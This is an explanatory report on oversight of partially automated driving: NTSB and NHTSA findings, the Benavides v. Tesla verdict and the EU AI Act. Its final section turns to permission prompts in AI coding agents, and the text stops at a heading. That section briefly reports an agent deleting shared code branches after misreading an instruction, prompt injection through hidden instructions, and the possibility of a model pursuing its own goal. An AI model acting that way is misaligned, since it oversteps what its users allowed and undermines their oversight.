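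The manual was also ambiguous. NTSB board member Christopher Hart noted in a concurring statement that US-27A is "arguably a highway". He added that very few owners read the manual, and that owners impressed by their car may experiment to find its limits.

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a truck in Delray Beach, Florida. The truck had slowed at a stop sign without stopping, and was crossing US Highway 441 from a farm's private road at about 11 mph. The car, travelling at 69 mph, went under the trailer and lost its roof, and its driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* lists Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing cause.

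The driver switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the impact, according to Overdrive's *Tesla sedan’s Autopilot system was active at time of fatal crash*, and the car did not detect his hands on the wheel for most of that time. He was roughly 1,000 feet from the truck when he switched it on. If Autopilot had refused to start on US 441, he would have had to keep steering, which would have given him a reason to look ahead. He might still have missed the truck, since people driving by hand also hit crossing vehicles. In both crashes, the NTSB also blamed the truck driver for failing to give way.

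### Recommendation H-17-41 and the replies

In September 2017, between the two crashes, the NTSB issued recommendation H-17-41 to the same six carmakers it had asked to improve their driver monitoring. The NTSB asked them to build in safeguards that limit automated control to the conditions it was designed for. In a companion recommendation, H-17-38, it asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that the carmakers had done so.

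At the time, federal policy applied the idea of an operational design domain mainly to Levels 3 to 5. The NTSB argued that it was just as important at Level 2, because those systems have more limitations. It cited the IIHS, which had written that driving automation "should self-enforce" its operating limits instead of relying on users to respect them.

Tesla objected that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment", as the NTSB (2021) reported in comments to NHTSA. The argument has some merit, since a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road the whole time and can notice conditions that no map records, such as children playing near the kerb. But drivers can only choose suitable roads if they know what the system fails to detect. The NTSB concluded that the Williston driver either did not know the manual's guidance or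 did not follow it. Tesla also applied its own principle inconsistently, since Autopilot already required a fastened seat belt to start and visible lane markings to steer.

The other five carmakers described the steps they were taking, according to IndustryWeek's *US Officials Slam Tesla Over Inaction on Safety Upgrades*. By February 2021 the NTSB had rated their responses acceptable and Tesla's unacceptable, though it kept the recommendation open for all six. That October the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk, again asking Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate (Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*). She wrote that Tesla was the only one of the six that "did not officially respond". Tesla had evidently given the NTSB its views without formally answering the recommendation.

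In its first reply, NHTSA (2018) wrote that it had no current plans to develop the verification method. It would instead use its powers over safety defects if it found a trend of defects or a system that did not perform as designed. NHTSA had already investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and found no incident in which it failed to perform as designed, but the problem was that the design let people use it on the road where the crash happened.

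After the NTSB repeated the recommendation, NHTSA (2020) gave fuller reasons for refusing:

- Operating conditions have many dimensions, including speed, road type, weather, lighting and traffic.
- Level 2 systems differ greatly, and makers can change them through software updates after sale.
- The law requires vehicle standards to be objective and practicable.
- If a system works only on mapped roads, testers can't safely examine its other limits on a closed track.
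- Level 2 systems rely on an attentive driver to manage the conditions anyway.

NHTSA saw no practical way to create a single method covering every system and every condition. It had good reasons not to attempt one, but a much simpler test would meet part of the NTSB's concern. An inspector could drive each car on a few ordinary roads with junctions and see whether a system meant for highways with ramps turns on. The car would pass if the system stayed off, so the inspector wouldn't need to recreate those roads on a track. This test would not cover weather or traffic, but it would have covered both Florida crashes.

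The NTSB called NHTSA's reliance on its defect powers "misguided" because it meant waiting for problems to occur. NHTSA later used those powers in the investigation that led to Tesla's December 2023 recall, more than seven years after the Williston crash.

A weakness of H-17-41 is that it holds carmakers to the conditions for which they designed a system but lets them choose those conditions. A company could comply by declaring that its system suits more roads, without improving it. Tesla offers FSD (Supervised) for ordinary streets, so Tesla's description of the product would not support restricting it to ramped highways.

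### How a car enforces a limit

Ford's BlueCruise shows how these checks work in practice. The steps below draw on the NTSB's account of the 2022 Mach-E.

1. The car finds its position by satellite and looks up the road on a detailed map. Hands-free driving requires a highway with ramps that Ford has approved, with lanes neither too wide nor too narrow and no very tight bends.
2. The forward camera looks for lane lines on both sides and reads speed limit signs. If a sign and the map disagree about the limit, the car uses the sign.
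3. The car checks that it is in the centre of its lane, that the driver is looking ahead and that she is applying force to the steering wheel.
4. If all the checks succeed, the system starts. If only the road is unsuitable for hands-free driving, the driver can still use the hands-required mode.
5. The car keeps checking the lane lines, its position in the lane and the driver's gaze while the system runs.

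A system can easily refuse to start, because the driver is already driving. Stopping partway through a trip is harder, because the driver may not be ready to take over. If the driver ignored every warning, the Autopilot version in the Williston crash eventually stopped the car in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. Hart found this troubling, noting that drivers often crash into slowed or stopped traffic at roadworks despite a mile or two of warning signs, while no signs warn of a car that stops by itself. He questioned whether a stopped car was less dangerous than a moving one with an unresponsive driver. Driver assistance in other cars may also fail to brake for a stopped car, as BlueCruise did in San Antonio with a car standing in a highway lane at night.

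Each kind of limit depends on something the car can measure, and each leaves some hazards undetected.

| Limit | How the car checks it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Satellite position and a stored map | Recent changes to the road, and whatever is on it at that moment |
| Lane | A camera looks for lane lines | An obstacle in a well-marked lane |
| Speed | The car compares its speed with a fixed maximum, or with the limit from signs or a map | Whether the sensors can detect a hazard in time at that speed |
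| Weather and light | Software looks for signs that the cameras' view has deteriorated | Deterioration that the software doesn't recognise |
| Companion systems | Software checks that another system, such as emergency braking, is on | Whether that system will work against the next hazard |

Carmakers can also use these checks to restrict a system without switching it off. When Autopilot in the Williston car could not determine the speed limit, it limited the cruising speed to 45 mph and displayed a message about a restricted road. The driver could go faster by pressing the accelerator, but the car slowed again when he released it.

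### What BlueCruise allowed

Ford was not among the six carmakers that received H-17-41, but it adopted the kind of map-based restriction the NTSB wanted. The NTSB praised the restriction because it doesn't rely on drivers to obey a manual. But the restriction covers only the hands-free mode. The hands-required mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, probably including divided roads with junctions like US-27A, and at up to 113 mph. The NTSB called that speed "clearly excessive" because it is well beyond what emergency braking can be expected to handle.

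BlueCruise also let drivers exceed the speed limit on approved highways. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers could set it to go up to 20 mph over that limit, or leave it off and still use BlueCruise. They could also switch off automatic emergency braking for the rest of a trip without losing BlueCruise. Nobody had done this in either of the 2024 crashes, but the option let drivers remove a backup when they were likely to be paying less attention.

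The Ford that crashed in Philadelphia was going 72 mph in a work zone where road signs had reduced the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph. The system did not adapt to the work zone. Lane closures or narrower lanes usually stop hands-free driving, but these lanes were still wide enough. A lower speed limit has no effect unless Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control is on, and the NTSB inferred that it was off because the car was going more than 20 mph over the limit. Even with it on, the driver could have chosen a setting that let the car go 65 mph.

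Based on the Mach-E's results in existing tests, the NTSB found that at 45 mph, the car's collision warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe. The crash would also have been much less violent, since a car has about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy at 72 mph as at 45 mph. But the driver was drunk and probably holding a phone, so she might not have responded to an earlier warning.

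Speed also mattered because Ford's cruise control fails to respond to stationary vehicles only when the car is traveling above 65 mph. At 45 mph, it could have slowed for the stopped Elantra if its sensors had detected the car with enough confidence. With a margin of 20 mph over the speed limit, a driver can exceed the 65 mph threshold on any road with a limit above 45 mph.

In April 2026 the NTSB (2026) wrote to Ford and to the US Department of Transportation about these gaps. It asked Ford to change BlueCruise in new vehicles in two ways:

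- Emergency braking must be on whenever BlueCruise is in use.
- Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control must use speed margins that reflect what the system can do, the traffic and the complexity of the road.

The NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation to write guidelines for all makers of Level 2 systems, including which safety systems should run alongside the automation and what maximum speeds to set "based on overall system capabilities". The department's existing policy on automated vehicles covers only Levels 3 to 5. The guidelines would not be binding, but the NTSB pointed out that the industry had accepted NHTSA's voluntary guidelines on distracting in-car devices.

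The NTSB listed hands-free driving in work zones with reduced speed limits as a deficiency, but it did not ask Ford to prohibit it and asked only for speed margins that suit the road. This seems proportionate, because some work zones have a lower speed limit but otherwise normal lanes. A driver who wants to speed can still press the accelerator or drive manually, but then she has to do some of the driving herself.

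### A stopped car on an approved road

The San Antonio crash is a harder case for operating limits because the Ford was within all of them. It was in hands-free mode on an approved highway, traveling at 75 mph, which was 5 mph over the speed limit but below BlueCruise's maximum of 80. Emergency braking was on, and the monitoring camera had classified the driver as attentive. But neither the cruise control nor the emergency braking responded to the stopped Honda.

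An operational design domain describes lasting conditions. A stopped car is an event that can happen within them, and federal policy treats a system's response to objects and events separately. A manufacturer can prevent a car from driving itself on certain roads, but that doesn't keep the car from encountering stopped vehicles on the roads where it can. To switch off in time, the system would have to detect the vehicle, and if it could do that reliably, it could brake instead.

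Ford could instead prevent BlueCruise from running in the conditions where a stopped car is most dangerous. If the system worked only up to 65 mph, the cruise control would no longer ignore stationary vehicles. Such a cap would be broadly in line with the NTSB's recommendation on maximum speeds. But on a highway with a limit of 70, the car would be slower than much of the traffic, and drivers might turn the system off. The car might also fail to brake even at the lower speed, because it would still depend on sensors that perform worse at night.

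Another option is to let the cruise control respond to stationary objects at higher speeds. Ford avoided this because it feared false alarms and sudden braking. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing low demonstrated hazard (Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026)). This weakens Ford's argument a little, but the investigation covered different cars, and a Ford set to brake for every suspicious object at 75 mph might brake needlessly more often than the Teslas did, or more sharply.

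Better sensing would reduce the need to choose between these errors. The NTSB says a new federal standard for emergency braking covers situations like the two Ford crashes. Euro NCAP already tests how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds of up to 130 km/h (81 mph). After Williston, the NTSB repeated its call for vehicles to broadcast their position and speed to one another, which could reveal a stopped car before any camera or radar detects it. The NTSB acknowledged that this works best when every vehicle has the equipment. Because the Honda in San Antonio was 25 years old, it would probably have been among the last vehicles to get it.

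### Fog, dust and glare

Weather limits are similarly hard to enforce, because a system that relies on cameras has to detect when their view is poor. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's FSD detects this and warns drivers properly. In March 2026 it escalated the investigation to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or seeks a recall.

The investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on Electrek's reporting. Nine crashes can't show how often this happens, or whether people driving by hand in the same conditions would have done better. To work that out, NHTSA would need to know how far people drive with FSD in poor visibility.

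On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information. One was for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla announced in 2021 that it was removing the forward radar from the Model 3 and Model Y and relying on cameras instead. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it doesn't show how large the benefit was or whether it applied to conditions like those in the nine crashes.

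NHTSA is also examining Tesla's 2024 change to the alert that tells drivers FSD's performance has deteriorated. Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Drivers can now notice it only by looking at the screen, which takes their eyes off the road in conditions such as fog.

Tesla had until 12 August to respond or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026. The right remedy depends on which part of the system failed. If the software detected the poor visibility but warned drivers too quietly or too late, Tesla could probably fix the alert with an update. If the software did not detect the poor visibility, a rule that switches FSD off in fog would never be triggered.

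## Foreseeable misuse and the maker's responsibility

A driver who ignores the rules for a supervised system and hurts somebody is usually at fault. The carmaker may be at fault too, if it could have predicted the misuse and done more to prevent it. A jury can divide responsibility for one crash among several parties. A regulator can also seek a recall of a car whose design encourages misuse, and doing so doesn't excuse any driver.

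A crash in Florida has become an important American test of this idea. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the largely undisputed facts. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a rural road with one lane in each direction. Cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and doing about 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

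McGee could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The road was outside the limits that Tesla's manual set for Autosteer, but the software let him use it there.

### The argument for a defective design

The case against a maker rests on four premises:

1. The maker could predict the misuse.
2. It could have reduced the misuse, or the harm from it, at an acceptable cost.
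3. It knew, or should have known, that warnings would not be enough.
4. A maker should take reasonable precautions against predictable misuse, as well as against failures in normal use.

If all four are true, a design without those precautions is defective even though the user broke the rules.

By 2019 Tesla had good reason to expect that some drivers would stop watching the road. Bainbridge had described the problem in 1983, and the NTSB had written to Tesla about it in 2017. Tesla also had data on McGee. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", which switch Autopilot off after repeated warnings. He frequently pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash he had received one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

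In its motion to overturn the verdict that followed, Tesla (2025) argued that people can misuse virtually any product, and that a manufacturer cannot be responsible for every misuse they might invent. The objection is fair if "predictable" means only "conceivable". But looking away from the road during a long automated drive is an obvious form of misuse, and Tesla's own system had repeatedly recorded this driver's inattention.

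McGee had also agreed to supervise. He had to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen before he first used it, and the car reminded him to keep his hands on the wheel each time he switched it on. He testified that he knew it was his job to stop at the sign. This is a good reason to hold him responsible, but Benavides and Angulo had not agreed to anything. Agreeing to pay attention also doesn't make a person able to do so for hours. And McGee seems to have misunderstood what he was supervising, because he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

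The plaintiffs proposed three main design changes, and the case for them is uneven. They said Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads outside its intended use, monitored the driver with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla answered that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, the Cadillac CT6, restricted it by map. Only four cars used a camera to monitor the driver. Map restrictions and driver cameras were therefore uncommon, but the exceptions show that they were possible. Tesla's software could also distinguish Card Sound Road from a highway, since it limited cruise control to 45 mph there.

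The braking proposal is weaker. According to Tesla, emergency braking in 2019 reacted only to the rear of a vehicle in the car's own lane, and no car on sale could have stopped in McGee's situation. His car detected the Tahoe, but Tesla says the detection ran in "shadow mode", where software collects data for future features and cannot operate the brakes. Braking for everything near the road would have caused more false alarms.

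A longer lockout after a strikeout would not have required a new sensor. One of the plaintiffs' experts said it would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Tesla called this speculation. But the burden on other drivers would have been small, because few attentive people would receive 23 strikeouts in three months.

Tesla also argued that drivers should decide where to use the system, and that a map-based limit would take a useful feature away from careful people. This argument has some force when the driver bears most of the risk, but on a public road other people share that risk and have no say. The objection is more useful for choosing between remedies, because a lockout for repeat offenders restricts far fewer people than a ban on using the system on whole classes of road.

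Strict limits could also make some drivers behave worse. A driver locked out of Autopilot may still use a phone while steering by hand. Others already hang weights on the wheel to avoid reminders. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been just as distracted without Autopilot, and other drivers have run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Weighing this objection requires knowing how many drivers would react badly and whether a distracted driver is safer with the automation than without it.

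Business groups supporting Tesla argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that adding warnings about obvious dangers will lead consumers to ignore warnings altogether. They may well be right, but if so, a maker can hardly rely on warnings to prevent a misuse that it expects.

Many of these crashes have other causes too. The Ford driver in Philadelphia was drunk and speeding. In San Antonio, the NTSB found that the driver of the stopped Honda was impaired by alcohol, which may have contributed to the crash. But several causes can each make a difference to the same crash, as alcohol and speed may have in Philadelphia.

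Alcohol weakens some versions of the argument for a defect. A better alert may do little for a drunk driver, so the argument has to rest on a measure that works without her cooperation, such as a lower maximum speed. A driver's drinking also affects juries. The jury cleared Tesla in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, and the driver in that crash had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School.

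### NHTSA's crash analysis

NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, after 11 incidents in which Teslas with Autosteer on hit stationary emergency vehicles or were involved in crashes at emergency scenes. By the time it closed the case in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. Investigators studied 446 of them, which occurred between January 2018 and August 2022, in depth. They assessed the other 510, which occurred up to August 2023, mainly from Tesla's accounts.

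NHTSA kept 467 crashes in its analysis. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and in 145 the car lost grip on a surface such as a wet road. The other 111 involved the inadvertent overrides described under mode confusion. NHTSA's exclusions included 75 crashes involving a test version of Full Self-Driving, so the findings mainly concern the older Autopilot.

The 211 frontal crashes caused 14 deaths and 49 injuries, by NHTSA's count. Investigators had enough data on 109 of the crashes to estimate how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

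| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share of the 109 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes (54%), the driver had at least five seconds to react, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than 500 feet. NHTSA also examined drivers' reactions in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before the crash, and in 78%, the driver either never steered or steered less than a second before it.

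One of the fatal crashes closely resembled the two Florida truck crashes. In July 2023, a Model Y travelling at highway speed near Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a truck that was turning across a rural highway. NHTSA inspected the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

The drivers in these crashes had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. This strongly supports the defect argument, because drivers could meet those criteria and still miss a hazard in plain view. It also weakens the reply that they had defied the car, since many had broken the rule to watch the road but had still done what the monitoring system required.

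NHTSA compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot did a lot of the driving and was easy to switch on, which encouraged confidence, but its checks on the driver were weak. In its closing summary, NHTSA wrote that the resulting gap between what drivers expected and what the system could do "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

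The analysis found that an attentive driver would have had time to react in most of the measured crashes. But it covers only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who saw a hazard and braked in time. It therefore can't show what share of Autopilot users were inattentive, or whether the same people would have crashed less often driving by hand.

### Recall 23V838 and the query that followed

Tesla filed recall 23V838 in December 2023. According to the filing, reproduced by AutoInformed, Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. Tesla therefore accepted the core of the defect argument, that the controls could fall short. But it disputed NHTSA's analysis of the crashes and continued to describe the driver as the operator, responsible for the car's movement at all times.

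The remedy was a software update with five parts, as described by NHTSA.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers confuse the modes | An optional way to start Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk |
| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks as the car approaches traffic controls, such as stop signs |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
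| Drivers stop supervising later in the trip | A one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the cabin camera is available |
| Alerts are hard to notice | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The suspension addresses a driver like McGee most directly. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, thought it would "probably" have kept him from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. But the remedy still let Autopilot run on roads like Card Sound Road, and only made its checks stricter near traffic controls.

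NHTSA opened a follow-up, Recall Query RQ24009, the day it closed the investigation. Its preliminary count of 20 crashes in cars with the new software included nine frontal crashes, six from loss of grip, and the five that involved inadvertent overrides. With the cabin camera covered, the agency's testers found no difference between the old and new software in how soon the car began to warn an inattentive driver.

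NHTSA also asked why Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the new checks after releasing them, and why it had left other updates out of the recall, including one meant to reduce crashes on wet roads. An update outside a recall may fix the same problem, but it lets the company avoid calling that problem a safety defect.

NHTSA asked for the mileage it needed to compare crash rates and for the number of strikeouts and suspensions each car had received. These counts could help it check whether suspended drivers changed their behaviour afterwards.

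By January 2026, Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not measure whether drivers supervise any better. NHTSA does not appear to have published a decision on the query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it.

### Does supervised automation make driving safer?

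Several of Tesla's objections depend on the claim that Autopilot prevents crashes. If it does, a rule that discourages its use could lead to more deaths. Elon Musk has claimed that Autopilot would have saved about half a million people if every car had it.

Tesla supports its claim with mileage statistics. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology and one for every 993,000 miles when its cars were driven without it. It put the American average at one crash per 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a Tesla on Autopilot crashes about one-ninth as often per mile as the average car.

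Much of that difference could come from the roads. People use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on streets with junctions and parked cars. Suppose automation has no effect on crashes, and every car crashes once per 5 million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere.

| Illustrative driving | Highway miles | Other miles | Expected crashes | Miles per crash |
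|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | 9 million | 1 million | 2.8 | 3.6 million |
| Manual | 2 million | 8 million | 8.4 | 1.2 million |

The automated cars seem three times as safe, even though the automation does nothing. Comparing Teslas with other Teslas doesn't remove this problem, because their drivers still choose when to switch Autopilot on. They may also take over when traffic becomes difficult, so that some of the riskiest miles count as manual driving.

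The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash. Tesla's published rates typically count crashes in which an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner, went off. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. If the American average Tesla uses includes police-reported crashes of every severity, the average for airbag crashes alone would be roughly one per 3.9 million miles, and Tesla's advantage would shrink from ninefold to about 1.6-fold. This correction is rough because belt tensioners can fire when airbags do not, and it does not account for the difference in roads.

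Some crashes are also missing from the data. A Tesla can report a crash automatically only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of this way. Other carmakers may learn of an even smaller share of their crashes. Most of those NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes, and the NTSB found that Ford's data systems did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. Comparing carmakers by a raw count of reports would therefore be unfair to Tesla, and NHTSA said it did not rely on such a count.

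In research published in 2024, the IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, compared crash rates and insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial automation, and found little evidence that it prevented crashes. Some Nissans with the system had fewer crashes, but the difference also appeared on slower roads where drivers would seldom use the system, so something else probably explained the difference.

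The researchers compared all the driving done in each car, which avoided the problem of drivers choosing when to use the system. But drivers use partial automation for only some of their miles, so a modest benefit is hard to detect this way. The studies also didn't cover Tesla. Their results are consistent with a small benefit but don't support anything like the advantage in Tesla's figures.

Automatic emergency braking has much better evidence behind it. The IIHS has found that cars with it rear-end other vehicles about half as often. The system works in the background while the driver steers, so it gives her little reason to stop watching the road.

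This distinction weakens a central argument against holding makers liable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that Tesla could have limited its legal risk by offering no driver assistance, and that large verdicts will lead companies to abandon features that save lives. But a maker could leave out automated steering and keep emergency braking, or keep both and supervise the driver better. The argument would be more persuasive if someone had shown that automated steering itself saves lives.

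### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Florida law uses two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Under either test, a maker can still be liable when the user broke a rule. But manufacturers are not liable for every accident, and a product need not have the safest possible design.

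Tesla asked Judge Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee had caused the crash. She refused in June 2025, explaining that a crash can have more than one legal cause as long as each was a substantial factor. She found that the plaintiffs had offered enough evidence that Autopilot's design encouraged McGee to rely on it too much, and that letting him use it on an unsuitable road added to the danger. They did not have to prove with certainty that he would otherwise have left his phone alone.

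The law on warnings is more favorable to manufacturers. Under Florida law, they need not warn of an obvious danger, and a user who never read a warning generally can't claim that better wording would have prevented his injury. An exception applies if the maker's own failure kept him from reading it, and the plaintiffs argued that Tesla's electronic-only manual was hard to access. These rules give a maker some protection when drivers ignore its manual, but not against a separate claim that it should have designed the car with such drivers in mind.

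On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, as Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). McGee had settled separately.

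In its motion after the verdict, Tesla stressed that Florida law judges a design by the scientific and technical knowledge of its time. This keeps a jury from faulting a company for not using technology that didn't exist in 2019. It is a good defence against the claim about braking, but it is less convincing against the claims about map limits and driver cameras, which a few cars already had, and a longer lockout, which needed only software.

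Tesla's other main argument was that McGee, not Autopilot, was driving, because he had his foot on the accelerator and his hands on the wheel for at least the last 20 seconds. However, it is undisputed that Autopilot stayed on to some degree while he pressed the pedal, and that the car kept steering within its lane. McGee controlled the speed but wasn't watching his speed or the lane. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed a notice that cruise control would not brake, but it gave no audible warning of the junction or the Tahoe.

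In February 2026, Judge Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal (2026)). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed their brief supporting Tesla, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

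The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the finding of a defect. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of misconduct approaching manslaughter, a much higher standard than for compensation. Tesla also points to *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages over the Delray Beach crash. Tesla says state law would in any case limit any punitive damages to three times its share of the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

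The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) adds that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weaker because a company's share of the blame doesn't measure how badly it behaved. A maker could be responsible for a third of a crash and still have been reckless.

The verdict shows that a jury can accept the defect argument while placing most of the blame on the driver. It binds no other court, and a different jury could divide the blame differently. The record of earlier misuse was also unusually clear, and the victims had never agreed to Tesla's terms. A driver who sued over his own injuries would have a harder case.

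### The EU's rules on foreseeable misuse and human oversight

A lawsuit like *Benavides* comes after somebody has been hurt, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to consider misuse before selling them. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider must first remove or reduce those risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Under this order, as in the defect argument, a provider can't simply warn about a problem it could have designed out.

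Article 14 covers human oversight. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and so that this oversight helps prevent or minimise the risks of foreseeable misuse too. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people in charge to:

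- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Under Article 26, deployers must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A provider or deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a large company, the higher of the two amounts is the limit.

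Most of Article 14 concerns what a supervisor can do. A stop button and a clear display would help satisfy it, but neither keeps someone attentive through months of uneventful work. Making people aware of automation bias may not help much either. Telling drivers about the car's limits did not prevent the crashes in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment. The word "effectively" could support a stricter reading that requires providers to show that real supervisors catch errors. Regulators and courts have not yet settled this.

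The EU has postponed these duties. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. Article 14 will not apply directly to cars, which remain under separate vehicle-approval law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

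The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective. If a defect and a third party's actions together injure someone, the maker's liability to the victim is not reduced. In a case like *Benavides*, a bystander could therefore claim full compensation from the carmaker, which might then try to recover part of it from the driver. In the actual case, in Florida, Tesla's share of the compensation was only 33%.

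This system is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models, because many of their uses are not high-risk. If a company repurposes a general-purpose system that was not high-risk for a high-risk use, such as screening job applicants, Article 25 makes that company the provider, with the duties in Articles 9 and 14. The original provider must normally help by supplying information and technical access. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so providers have a legal reason to prohibit such uses even if they cannot prevent them.

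## Approval prompts in AI agents

A permission prompt, like a car's reminder to hold the wheel, calls for a small physical response from a supervisor. A car has to keep moving while it waits for the driver, but an agent can usually wait for hours without doing any harm, and it doesn't take the action if nobody answers the prompt.

### How a permission prompt works

In a coding agent like Claude Code, the process runs roughly as follows:

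1. The model proposes an action, such as a command to delete a folder.
2. The software that runs the model checks the proposal against its rules, which allow some actions and forbid others.
3. If no rule decides the matter, the software pauses and shows the user the proposed action.
4. The user approves it once, approves it along with similar actions in future, or refuses.
5. The software carries out the action or tells the model that the user refused.

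*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reports that Claude Code used to need approval to edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and read files outside the folder where it started. The software enforces the pause for approval, so the model can't skip it by misjudging an action. Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit was not enforced by software in this way.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may be overeager, like the agent that deleted branches of code from a shared server after misreading an instruction. It may make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared database for a test copy. Someone may have hidden instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may pursue a goal of its own, which Anthropic did not see in practice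 when it wrote the post.

A user who reads and understands every prompt could stop the agent in all four cases. But a click doesn't show that the user read the prompt, just as force on a steering wheel doesn't show that the driver is watching the road. The maker also supplies an option to approve all similar actions, which lets the user skip later prompts much as a weight hung on the wheel lets a driver avoid holding it.

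### Approval rates and settings

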